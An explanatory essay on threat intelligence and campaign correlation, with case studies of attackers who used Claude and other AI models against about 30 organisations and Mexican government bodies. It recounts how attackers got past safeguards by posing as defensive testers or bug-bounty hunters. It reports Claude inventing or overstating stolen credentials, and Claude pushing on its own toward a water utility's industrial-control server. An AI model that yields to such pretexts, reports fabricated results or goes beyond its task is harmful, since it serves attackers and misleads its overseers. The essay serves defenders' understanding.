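# Sharing threat intelligence on cyber campaigns spread across cloud providers, accounts and countries

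## How investigators reconstruct an attack campaign

Cyber threat intelligence is evidence about computer attackers and their methods, analysed so that defenders can act on it. Security companies, government agencies and the security teams of large firms produce it, and much of their work is deciding which break-ins belong to the same campaign, a set of intrusions that one actor carries out for one purpose. An attacker who gets into one ministry or payment company usually goes on to others, but the victims seldom know of one another. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026), a review of how defenders produce and share threat intelligence, points out that attackers reuse an attack against many targets while each organisation sees only one instance.

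Linking the instances of a campaign requires someone with records from several of them. For most of the field's history, that was a government agency or a security company with customers in many places. Attackers now also run parts of their operations through AI models, so some of the evidence is held by AI developers, cloud providers and the companies whose accounts were stolen. These companies may be in several countries, and possibly none of them has enough evidence to notice the campaign.

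### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose an attacker stole a few thousand customs documents from a freight company in Antwerp. A clerk received an email that seemed to come from a shipping line, followed the link and installed what he thought was a document viewer. The program collected the passwords on his laptop and sent them to a server the attacker had rented. The attacker then signed in as the clerk and copied the documents from the company's cloud storage. The download set off an alarm because it happened at three in the morning, when nobody at the company usually downloads files.

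An investigator starts with telemetry, the records that systems keep of what happens on them. The mail system has the message, the login service has the time and internet address of each sign-in, the cloud storage has a line for every file the attacker copied, and the fake viewer is still on the laptop. The investigator has to separate the attacker's traces from thousands of records of ordinary work. For example, the address of the rented server belongs to the attacker but the name of the clerk's laptop does not, though the two can look much alike in a log. Attackers also use programs that come with Windows. An extraction tool that doesn't account for this will list the fingerprint of such a program as a sign of attack, which sets off false alarms for everyone who receives the list. Of the 18 practitioners whom Vasan and colleagues surveyed, 13 named sifting noisy logs as a difficulty.

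She ends up with a short list. The server's address, the domain behind the link and the hash of the viewer (a short code computed from a file's contents that identifies the file) are indicators of compromise, concrete traces that anyone can search for. The rest are tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), or how the attacker works: fake shipping papers, a password stealer, a night-time sign-in, then bulk copying from cloud storage. Investigators usually describe TTPs in the terms of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, so that one firm's "bulk copying" and another's "mass download" are recorded under the same entry.

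The investigator then looks for overlaps with other attacks. She sends her list to a security company with customers across Europe, none of whom has seen the hash. But when the viewer sends stolen passwords to the attackers, it labels its traffic with a misspelled browser name. The security company finds the same misspelling in records from a Spanish port authority that are six weeks older. The server in the Spanish case had a different address, but its name followed the same pattern. A search for that pattern leads to a third server and another victim, a customs broker in Poland who had not noticed the attack.

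Investigators rely on small details to link attack infrastructure. *Confetti Magic* (2026) is a case study of an operational relay box network, a set of disposable relay machines that attackers route their traffic through to hide where it comes from. After the security community exposed the older relays, new ones appeared, and investigators could still tie them to the old ones through reused behaviour and a fixed naming habit. The evidence potentially links the new relays to UAT-7810, a group that provides such infrastructure. Links of this type need care because, if a provider serves more than one attacker, those who share a relay may have nothing else in common.

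The same question arises in the freight case. Two unrelated customers of one hosting firm can end up with the same address. If the fake viewer is for sale on a criminal forum, many gangs may be using it with the same misspelling. But the combination of the misspelling, the server names, the order of the steps and three victims who all handle customs papers makes coincidence unlikely. The analyst therefore groups the three cases, gives the cluster a provisional label and waits for more evidence. Correlation means establishing that records held by different parties belong to one actor, and every later step depends on getting it right.

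Analysts can sometimes group cases by TTPs alone. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this with two groups that attack cloud systems: Muddled Libra, a criminal gang, and Silk Typhoon, which works for a state. In *Novel Technique to Detect Cloud Threat Actor Operations*, Unit 42 listed the alert rules that each group's known techniques should trigger. There were nearly 70 for Muddled Libra and just over 50 for Silk Typhoon, with only three in common. Unit 42 then looked at a year of alerts from 22 industries and found each pattern in industries that the group was publicly known to target. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because Unit 42 already knew both groups and picked them for their very different methods. An alert that fits Muddled Libra's list can also come from another attacker using the same technique.

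Attribution, the judgement of who is behind a campaign, comes last. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) describes the SolarWinds case. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that spies had hidden malware in updates of Orion, SolarWinds' network management product, and had used it to reach American government agencies and large companies. Several security firms shared their findings. Similarities with older code, the control servers, the intruders' patience (they lay low for months, using legitimate credentials) and the choice of victims together pointed to APT29, a group backed by Russia, though none of these clues would have been enough alone.

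This work takes analysts weeks per report, according to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in security, and attackers make it harder by planting false flags and borrowing other groups' tools. The freight cluster might well never get a name, because three victims, one sloppy program and a preference for night work would not be enough evidence for one, but defenders can still block the attacker.

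### The Pyramid of Pain

There is a general reason why the decisive clue in the freight case was a misspelling rather than an internet address. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on APT1, a hacking group it identified as a unit of the Chinese army. David Bianco, a security specialist, noticed that defenders were loading the report's long list of domain names into their filters but mostly ignoring its data on how the group's tools behaved. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) he ranked traces by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders can recognise and block them.

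File hashes are at the bottom of Bianco's pyramid. A hash identifies a file almost without error, but changing one bit of the file changes its hash. Internet addresses come next, and a competent attacker can replace them easily. Domain names are slightly harder to replace, because somebody has to register, pay for and host them, and a new one can take a day or two to become visible across the internet. The next level is the artifacts that a tool leaves on a network or machine, such as an odd label in its web requests. If defenders detect one, the attacker must work out what gave the tool away and fix it. An attacker who loses a whole tool must find or write another and learn to use it. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are at the top, because attackers whose habits defenders can recognise must change them or give up.

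Bianco was writing about blocking, but his ranking also helps analysts link cases, since a trace that is hard to change tends to survive from one intrusion to the next. However, the durable traces are often the least distinctive. Many attackers send phishing emails, whereas a matching hash is close to proof that two victims received the same file. Analysts therefore look for specific habits, or for several habits together. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since built the idea into a method for making detection rules harder to evade. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes this method, which uses the same principle that the effort required of the attacker rises with the level.

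These judgments about what is hard for attackers to replace date from 2013. Replacing a tool was hard because it took a programmer's time, and an AI model that writes code reduces that time. If attackers can get a new tool for every victim, links based on tools and artifacts will weaken first, and investigators will have to rely more on TTPs and on records from outside the victim's network.

### Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame

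Investigators have used shared code to link operations that looked unrelated. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in June 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. On 14 October 2011 CrySyS, a laboratory at Budapest University of Technology and Economics, alerted the American security company Symantec to new malware it had named Duqu. Symantec's analysis, *W32.Duqu* by Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, describes Duqu as nearly identical to Stuxnet but designed for espionage. It concludes that Duqu was written either by the people who wrote Stuxnet or by people with access to Stuxnet's source code.

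The link between Duqu and Stuxnet is strong because it depends on access to source code. By 2011 anyone could get a copy of the finished Stuxnet program, but building a different program from its parts requires the original code its programmers worked on. The Russian security company Kaspersky came to a similar view by comparing drivers, the low-level components that the two programs used to infect a machine. In *Duqu and Stuxnet Not the Only Malicious Programs*, Kaspersky's experts attributed both to one team and one underlying platform, possibly much older than Stuxnet. They named the platform "Tilded" because its makers liked file names that begin with a tilde.

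Researchers discovered Flame in May 2012 and first concluded that a different team from Stuxnet's had made it, because its developers had worked differently. Kaspersky's researchers then found that a module in the early 2009 version of Stuxnet was a Flame plugin. Kaspersky's *Resource 207* (2012), named after the module, makes a narrower claim than the one about Duqu, which is that the Flame and Stuxnet teams cooperated at least once, early on.

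Kaspersky held evidence linking Flame to Stuxnet for about twenty months before recognizing it. According to its research site, Securelist, an automatic system received a sample in October 2010 and classified it as a new variant of Stuxnet. Analysts saw no resemblance, assumed the system was wrong and renamed the sample Tocy.a. After Flame was discovered, they searched the company's stored samples for older relatives and found Tocy.a. They then checked the logs and learned that the system had made the match because the sample resembled Stuxnet's resource 207.

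### The well-placed observer

Kaspersky could make that link because it had received samples of both programs and had kept the samples and the logs. The method depends on an observer who sees enough of the traces, for long enough, to notice that they match. Without such an observer, investigators can miss a link without realizing it, as would have happened if the Spanish port authority in the freight case had bought its security from a different company. An AI developer can sometimes be that observer, as Anthropic was in 2025 for the campaign it labelled GTG-1002.

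Security companies may not generally see enough of a campaign to reconstruct it. In *The CTI Echo Chamber*, Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract attackers, victims and indicators from 13,308 public threat reports covering two decades. They found that each vendor's reports leaned towards certain regions and industries, and that there was typically little overlap between vendors' intelligence, though a few core providers may offer a broad view. Vendors know more than they publish, so the real overlap could be larger, but readers can't tell from published reports alone.

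National borders further limit what investigators can see, because security companies get telemetry from the places where customers run their software. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Beyond Borders* (2026), the Chinese government allegedly banned the software of more than a dozen American and Israeli security firms in January 2026, including Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Check Point, over worries that it could send confidential information abroad. A firm that loses its Chinese customers also loses the telemetry that would reveal attacks on them.

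When attackers use AI, the evidence is also split by type of record. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a white paper from a French non-profit that is assembling a coalition on the subject, describes what is visible from three vantage points: the model, the network and the endpoint (laptops and other devices that people use). The table below lists these three and adds the other organisations that usually hold part of the evidence.

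| Vantage point | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Prompts, attempts to get round the model's safeguards, the steps of an AI agent, signs of automated abuse | Mostly, whether an attempt succeeded against a victim; use of other companies' models; almost all use of its own open-weight models, which anyone can download and run |
| Cloud provider | Which account rented which machine; each request to its storage and computing services, with the credential behind it | Whether the person behind a valid credential is its rightful owner; prompts to models that run elsewhere |
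| Identity or email provider | Sign-ins with time, address and device; phishing messages; changes to an account | What an intruder does in systems that do not rely on its service |
| Network security firm | Traffic to the servers from which attackers steer their programs; delivery of malicious files; movement from machine to machine | Prompts, and so whether AI had any part in the attack |
| Endpoint security firm | Programs, files and behaviour on devices that run its software; which data the intruder touched | AI use, which happens earlier and elsewhere; devices without its software |
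| Victim | Its own logs and its own losses | Attacks on others; the attacker's preparations |

Even a cloud provider with complete records can miss a campaign inside its own systems. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, explain that an intruder with a stolen credential lists and opens files exactly as a developer would, so no single record looks wrong. Analysts therefore need to examine related actions together, but cloud systems commonly give a user a temporary credential for each session and log every action under it. Grouping records by that credential splits a campaign into as many pieces as the attacker had sessions. Grouping them by network address instead may combine the activity of unrelated users who share a connection.

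The problem gets worse when different organizations hold the records. The Paris Peace Forum notes that the three kinds of record come in different formats, on different time scales and under different legal regimes, with no common vocabulary for events, and that correlating them is harder than sharing them. For example, an AI developer might have a prompt from Tuesday afternoon asking for a script that copies files from cloud storage, and an endpoint firm might have a script of that kind from Tuesday evening. The two records share no account name or session number. To link them, someone would have to compare the scripts or find the victim's name in the prompt.

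The Forum adds that a defender rarely needs to know during an intrusion whether a machine wrote the malicious file, and that the value of combined records lies in showing how threats change over time. That seems right for a single intrusion. But the AI developer's records could be much more useful for linking intrusions than the Forum suggests, since one account with prompts about a freight company, a port authority and a customs broker would link the intrusions at all three.

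### Channels for sharing

When no single observer sees enough of a campaign to reconstruct it, defenders must share evidence, which they can do in several ways. The most visible is the public report, such as Mandiant's report on APT1, which anyone can read, including the attacker.

Machine-readable feeds are faster. Most use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), an open standard for describing indicators, malicious programs, techniques and attackers as separate objects, along with the relationships among them. A STIX file on the freight case would list the fake viewer, the server and the fact that the viewer reports to the server. The recipient's software could then load the server's address into a filter without anyone retyping it. Ten of the 18 practitioners surveyed by Vasan and colleagues exchange intelligence through platforms such as MISP, which is open source.

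Much of the exchange happens in private, where senders mark information to limit onward sharing, usually with the Traffic Light Protocol. TLP:RED restricts information to its direct recipients, TLP:AMBER lets them share it within their organisation and with its clients on a need-to-know basis, TLP:GREEN allows sharing with the wider community of defenders, and TLP:CLEAR allows sharing with everyone. The related Permissible Actions Protocol limits what recipients may do with an indicator, because even connecting to an attacker's server can alert the attacker. Senders rely on recipients to follow these markings, since nothing in the file prevents forwarding.

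Members of information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) keep such promises reasonably well. Each centre serves one industry, such as banking, health care or electricity, and its members share reports of what they have seen, often without the victim's name. National response teams, usually called CERTs or CSIRTs, do similar work for a country. They take reports of incidents, warn organisations at risk and deal with their counterparts abroad. In the freight case, the investigator might send the full findings to a transport ISAC under TLP:AMBER, ask the Belgian team to contact the Polish one about the customs broker, and publish a shorter account once the servers are down.

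Before any of that, she has to remove whatever identifies her own company, and this is what worries practitioners most. In the survey, 17 of the 18 practitioners named the exposure of private personal or organisational information as a problem. Simple rules are hard to apply because the victim's hostnames, which must be removed, may have the same form as the attacker's, which are the reason for sending the report. If she removes too much, the recipient has little to search for, but removing too little can bring liability under data protection law.

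Vasan and colleagues also tested whether language models could do some of this work, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded, and the open-weight GLM 5.2. Given one instruction and a full report on a malware sample, the models recovered between a quarter and a third of the indicators that human analysts had marked. They did well at finding the details to redact when the instructions put privacy first. When asked for STIX files, they preserved every finding but also added relationships that the evidence did not support. These false links are the most worrying error for campaign work, because they pass every format check and then look like real correlations in the recipient's database.

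### How much gets shared

Vasan and colleagues cite figures showing that 67% of security vendors analyse threats and 17% share intelligence. The figures come from *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology measured sharing by experiment instead of surveying vendors. They wrote a harmless program with some of the behaviour of a keylogger, which records what a user types, and submitted a distinct copy to each of 30 vendors. The vendors were antivirus companies, platforms that collect threat data, and sandboxes, which run suspicious files in isolation. Whenever a copy ran, it contacted a web domain the researchers controlled, and the domain name it requested contained a code identifying that copy and the machines it had already run on. It also dropped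 a second program that extended the trail. If a copy sent to only one vendor later ran on another vendor's machines, the file had been passed on.

Twenty of the 30 copies received an analysis, almost always within half an hour. Five vendors passed something on, and two helped get a domain suspended, the step that takes a server address away from an attacker. Four central vendors that collect and distribute data handled most of the redistribution. Galloway and colleagues report in their conference slides that five of nine antivirus companies took in material from the platforms and one gave any back.

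The 17% figure describes what 30 vendors with open submission pages did with one unremarkable file each. The researchers could detect an exchange only if it led someone to run the file or look up its domain. The study also found that vendors share domain names considerably more often than files. The figure covers automatic sharing, through which most indicators travel, and not the conversations between analysts at rival firms that helped to settle the SolarWinds case. Most of the vendors tested did not share what they learned through automatic channels.

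Speed also varied. Filters often blocked a suspicious domain within a day, while suspension took eight to eleven days. One antivirus company appeared to wait about two days before passing files to a central platform. Such a delay may give a vendor's paying customers an exclusive benefit, but it also gives the attacker more time.

Two other findings from Galloway and colleagues matter more for reconstructing a campaign than the headline percentages. Vendors copy from one another, so three vendors flagging the same domain may all be relying on a single observation. The record of which program produced another is also often lost when files pass between vendors. One vendor would run the original program, while another would receive only the second program it had dropped, often without the record linking them. In the freight case, one company would have the fake viewer and another would have whatever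 the viewer installed next, and neither would know that the two files were related.

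## GTG-1002: a campaign that one AI developer could follow

In mid-September 2025, an automated filter at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, flagged suspicious activity on the company's own service. Over the next ten days, its investigators connected the activity to attempted break-ins at roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It labelled the attackers GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the case.

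During those ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified "affected entities as appropriate" and worked with authorities it did not name. Everyone else learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after the first alert. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies its models' capabilities, testified to Congress on 17 December that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). So the attackers may have worked undisturbed for up to two weeks before the bans began.

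### Where the traces lay

The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs for a user. They built a software framework around it that divided each attack into small jobs, gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude and carried the results from one session to the next. The instances operated hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. Most were open-source tools that security testers also use. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the attackers claimed to be security firm employees doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

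In one attack that Anthropic describes, Claude scanned the target's systems and found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. Claude looked up ways to exploit the flaw, wrote the code, and used a callback from the target's system to confirm that it worked. This took one to four hours. A human operator then spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in. Claude then entered the network and looked for internal services.

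Evidence from such an attack ends up in several places. The target's logs should show the scan and the server's call to an outside address. The attackers ran their tools on dedicated machines, and if they rented those, the hosting company has records too. But Anthropic had the most informative evidence, including the search for an exploit, the exploit code and the summary Claude wrote for the operator. In another attack, Claude signed in to a database with stolen credentials, copied the password hashes, created a new user account as a back door and sorted the data by intelligence value. It also kept notes on the services it had found and the credentials it had collected, so that one operator could take over from another.

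In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, a commentary for the security training organisation SANS, Rob Lee argues that the opening stages of the attack took place inside Anthropic's service, where the targets' security teams could not see them. This is true of the research and exploit-writing but less true of the reconnaissance, because a scan has to reach the system it is scanning. Still, systems on the internet receive scans all day, so the targets had little reason to single these out.

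### Thirty targets in one set of logs

The 30 organisations could hardly have worked out that they had the same attackers. They were in different industries and countries, and the attackers hid the origin of their traffic by sending it through their own private network. The attackers also used familiar techniques and common tools. If a bank and a chemical company had compared their records, they might have learned only that somebody had scanned both of them with a popular free program, which happens to most companies with a website. The attacks had no obvious shared clue like the misspelled browser name that linked the freight company to the port authority.

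The link was much easier to see at Anthropic, because the work against every target passed through the same service. Attackers normally keep their target lists and working notes on their own machines, so investigators can read them only if they get hold of one of those machines. GTG-1002 had Claude write the notes, so Anthropic, which has its own threat intelligence team, had records of the attackers' side of the campaign.

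Anthropic still had to connect the attackers' activity across accounts. Graham told the committee that the attackers had set up many accounts, with separate instances of the model working on parts of attacks against different targets. Each part tended to look harmless. Grouping the records by account would have split up the campaign, much as temporary credentials split up the record of an intruder's work in a cloud system. Anthropic has not published how it matched the accounts, though its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data. It had an advantage over the victims because its records all came from one system and it could compare them without asking another company for permission.

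In its logs, Anthropic also counted thousands of requests at the campaign's peak, arriving at several per second, which is too fast for a person at a keyboard. In some of the work, Claude took in a lot of data and produced little text. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a human reader. A victim can notice that requests arrive quickly, but it cannot see what happens to its data afterwards.

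Attackers' use of AI can therefore concentrate evidence or scatter it, depending on the models they choose. GTG-1002 ran its operation through one developer's hosted model, which left a record with that developer. An open-weight model would have left no such record, and when attackers divide the work between several developers' models, each developer sees only part of it.

Graham argued from this that Anthropic could detect the group and warn the American government only because the attackers had to use an American model, since export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. If Chinese models caught up, he warned, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." His point about evidence is sound, but his argument assumes that attackers will choose the most capable model over the most private one.

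Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the network equipment company Cisco, thought the choice of Claude was strange for this reason. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, she said it would make more sense for a state group to build something in-house, and suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to notice them. That suggestion doesn't fit well with their efforts to hide their origin, split up the tasks and mislead the model. Graham's explanation, that Claude was better at coding and at working as an agent, seems more likely. But Saade's reasoning may apply to the next group, since Anthropic's publicity gives any careful attacker a reason to avoid Claude.

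When one company holds the evidence, everyone else also depends on that company to notice the attack. If Anthropic's filters had missed the campaign, some victims might have found their own intrusions, but probably no one would have linked them. After the filters caught it, Anthropic alone decided whom to tell and in how much detail.

### What Anthropic could not see

Anthropic says it can see only how Claude was used, so its records would not include any attacks the group made by other means. The attackers built the framework themselves, and Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that it was the hardest part of the system to build and took the most human work.

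It's also hard to tell from the logs which attacks succeeded. Claude often overstated its results, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. A log entry about a stolen administrator password might therefore be invented, and the victim's own records are the best way to find out. Anthropic says it "validated" a handful of intrusions but doesn't explain how, so the true number could be higher. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo on the case by the think tank IAPS, describes the operation's impact as unknown.

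The largest blind spot is what happened next. Anthropic found evidence that the attackers handed their access to victims' networks to other teams, which may never have used Claude. Banning an Anthropic account does not remove a back-door account in a victim's database, which keeps working until the victim finds and deletes it.

For that, the victim needs details such as the dates, the vulnerable service, the stolen credentials and the name of any account the attackers created. A cloud provider that rented machines to the attackers needs the machines' addresses and the times of use, so that it can identify the customer and whatever else that customer had rented. A provider might also have victims among its clients. In Anthropic's example, Claude found metadata endpoints, which are internal addresses from which a cloud machine can often obtain temporary credentials. A provider that knew which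 machine was involved could check whether anyone had used that machine's credentials elsewhere.

Network security firms would have wanted the addresses of the relays and of the servers that received the callbacks. They could search their customers' traffic for these addresses and perhaps find victims missing from Anthropic's logs. Graham testified that Anthropic collected technical indicators and took steps to share them with partners, so some of these firms may have received the addresses, but the public report doesn't include them.

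### The critics

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was quick to write that the report had no indicators of compromise and that the techniques it described were off-the-shelf ones that defenders could already detect. Toby Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that, without indicators, an organisation cannot tell from the report whether it was a victim. He added that the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign counterparts had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign.

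The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected more complaints. A specialist who writes as djnn listed what such a report usually contains, including domain names, file hashes, the attackers' tools and a mapping to ATT&CK. djnn also asked how a national response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent in a network. The Stack noted that a month earlier the security company Volexity had published a report, with indicators, on a hacking group that it believed was using language models.

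Publishing hashes of the attackers' tools would have been nearly useless, because most of the tools were open-source programs and a match would often have led to a legitimate tester. Beaumont's own point that existing detections would catch the tools implies as much. A list of addresses and domains would have been more useful. Published in November, it would have blocked little, but it would have let a company search its September logs, which is what Murray's worried reader would want to do.

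Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He told CyberScoop that the company did not want to share them with the general public. This can be reasonable, since attackers can also learn from a published list what gave them away. Anthropic did not explain its reasons, and according to a BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database, it did not answer that outlet's requests for technical information.

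The private sharing is also hard to assess because Anthropic hasn't named the recipients. Graham told Congress that they included other frontier AI laboratories and that Anthropic had shared information about the threat with the US government. When a congressman asked what CISA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, could see of such incidents, Graham was not familiar with the specifics. Another member asked which part of the department to thank for its cooperation, and Graham offered to follow up. He does not run the threat intelligence team, so his answers are weak evidence that the department was left out. Still, an outsider cannot tell whether a chemical company in Germany, for example, would have heard anything if Anthropic had not already identified it as a target.

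Critics similarly objected that the report attributes the campaign to China without supporting evidence. Klein and Graham supplied some afterwards. Klein described overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. Both men mentioned the operators' working hours, which matched a Chinese office day of roughly nine to six with lunch breaks. The operators also stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had further evidence that he could not disclose.

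The shared infrastructure is potentially the strongest of these clues, but outsiders cannot examine it, and several groups may use the same relay network. Beijing shares its office hours with Singapore and Taipei, and an attacker can imitate them. One company made this judgement from material it did not publish, whereas in the SolarWinds case several companies had evidence and compared it. MITRE ATT&CK now lists the campaign under "a likely China nexus espionage actor", which seems about right. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) reports that China's foreign ministry objected that the accusation came without evidence.

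### The automation figure

The report's most quoted figure, the 80 to 90% attributed to AI, is not clearly defined. The full report calls it a share of "tactical operations", with people supplying the remaining 10 to 20% of "total effort". A shorter Anthropic post under the same title calls it a share of the campaign, and Graham described it as a share of work that had previously required humans. These are different quantities. For example, if effort includes the time people spent building the framework, their share could be much larger.

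Anthropic bases the estimate on the operation's tempo, volume of requests and patterns of activity, but gives no calculation. Its two worked examples are inconclusive. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the working time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%, which is mostly below the range Anthropic gives for the campaign.

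The number of human decisions is unclear too. Anthropic's post mentions perhaps four to six critical decision points "per hacking campaign". This probably means per organisation attacked, because in the full report operators begin "campaigns" by entering a target. Across 30 targets, that would allow for well over a hundred decisions, though most of the attacks presumably ended before the later ones. Lee took the figure to cover the entire operation.

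On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic corrected the attack speed given in the shorter post from thousands of requests per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original figure was too high by a factor of several hundred or more, but Lee's commentary on the December hearing still used it.

Most of this matters little to a company trying to find an intruder, because the damage is the same whether a person or an AI typed the commands, but it matters more to anyone planning defences. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but complained that defenders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were.

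### Acting on one company's account

Whether Anthropic's evidence was enough depends on who had to act. An organisation that Anthropic contacted directly could search its own systems if the notice was specific. Another AI developer could use the indicators to look for the same group among its own customers. This may have been the best use of the indicators, since attackers who lose their Claude accounts are likely to try a competitor. Anthropic's evidence alone was probably enough for these recipients, because they could check it against their own records. The proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange would give such alerts a standard form.

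The public account gave other defenders very little to check, but politicians acted on it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) records that three Republican chairmen cited the account thirteen days after its publication, when they asked Anthropic to testify. At the hearing, one congressman called the campaign an AI-powered attack "against our country". Graham's written statement had described the targets as foreign governments and global companies, though some of the companies may be American. CyberScoop's article began by reporting that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported 30 targets and a handful of breaches. Anthropic named no victims, so reporters and politicians had nobody else they could easily ask.

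Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. Anthropic did have something to gain, and Graham used the case to argue for chip controls. But the company also had to admit that attackers had used its product to get into government agencies, and the critics quoted by The Stack and CyberScoop offered no evidence that the intrusions had not happened. Their stronger complaint was that they could not verify Anthropic's account. If one victim or hosting company had confirmed its part of the story, that would have answered much of this complaint.

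Anthropic has since published more. In 2026 it mapped 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity to the techniques in ATT&CK, and some of the results went into Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers, among others, a group whose methods match those of Russian state hackers. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that the report includes indicators of compromise that security teams can use. Anthropic could presumably have released at least a partial list of indicators for GTG-1002 too, once it had finished banning the accounts.

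## The Mexican government and FortiGate attacks: work divided between AI models

GTG-1002 left most of its evidence with Anthropic because the attackers worked mostly through Claude. Two campaigns made public in February 2026 left evidence with more than one AI developer. One attacker used Claude and an OpenAI model to break into Mexican government bodies. Another used Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to attack FortiGate firewalls, which are devices from the American company Fortinet that control traffic into an organisation's network. Outsiders were able to reconstruct both campaigns because the attackers had left working files on servers that anyone could open.

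### The breach of Mexican government bodies

The attacker's logs begin on 27 December 2025, according to Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), and the intrusions continued until mid-February. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, published an account in late February and a technical report in April. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) lists the victims Gambit named: the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. The attacker copied about 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so that figure probably includes companies, dead people or duplicates.

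Accounts also differ on the number of victims and attackers. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, reported Gambit's early count of ten government agencies and a financial institution, but by April the count was nine agencies. Check Point, another security company, describes a single operator, while the news site Live Science describes a small group.

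Claude did most of the technical work. The attacker told it that the job was a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Claude refused at first and pointed out that honest testers have no reason to delete logs. The attacker then got past its safeguards, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

*AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems, gives the most detailed account of a single intrusion. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack on the Monterrey water utility, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the utility's industrial equipment. The attacker had shown no interest in such equipment,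 but Claude identified the server as a valuable target and tried a long list of passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

The attacker used OpenAI's models mainly for analysis. Dragos found that the models processed data collected from victims and turned it into structured Spanish text. According to Gambit, the attacker also consulted ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, for instance to ask which credentials a system required. OpenAI, however, said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply.

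Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI's models may have refused the requests that looked like hacking and processed the ones that looked like office work. Sorting government records into a report looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the records were stolen. Anthropic had logs of the theft, but OpenAI did not.

### How other companies confirmed the campaign

Gambit found the campaign while testing new ways to observe hackers online. It came across publicly accessible evidence of several recent attacks, and the evidence from one included long conversations with Claude about Mexican government systems. Gambit then asked Dragos to help with the water utility.

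Gambit had a reason to make the story sound dramatic, because it announced $61 million in funding the day it published its research. But other companies had their own evidence, which was the main thing missing from the public account of GTG-1002. Oasis Security analysed files and Claude logs from a US server the attacker had used. The Japanese security company Trend Micro had tracked the attacker as SHADOW-AETHER-040 since late 2025, and had also found a control server that exposed the attacker's conversations with an AI agent.

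Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes how the company matched its own case to the published one. An early news report was consistent with what Trend Micro had seen. A fuller report then included indicators of compromise, which Trend Micro used to confirm that both reports were about the group it was tracking. Without the published indicators, it would have had only a strong resemblance.

The conversations on the exposed server covered six Mexican government bodies over nine days. Trend Micro had also seen the attacker target financial, aviation and retail companies in Latin America, so an investigator with only the server's conversations would have underestimated the campaign's size.

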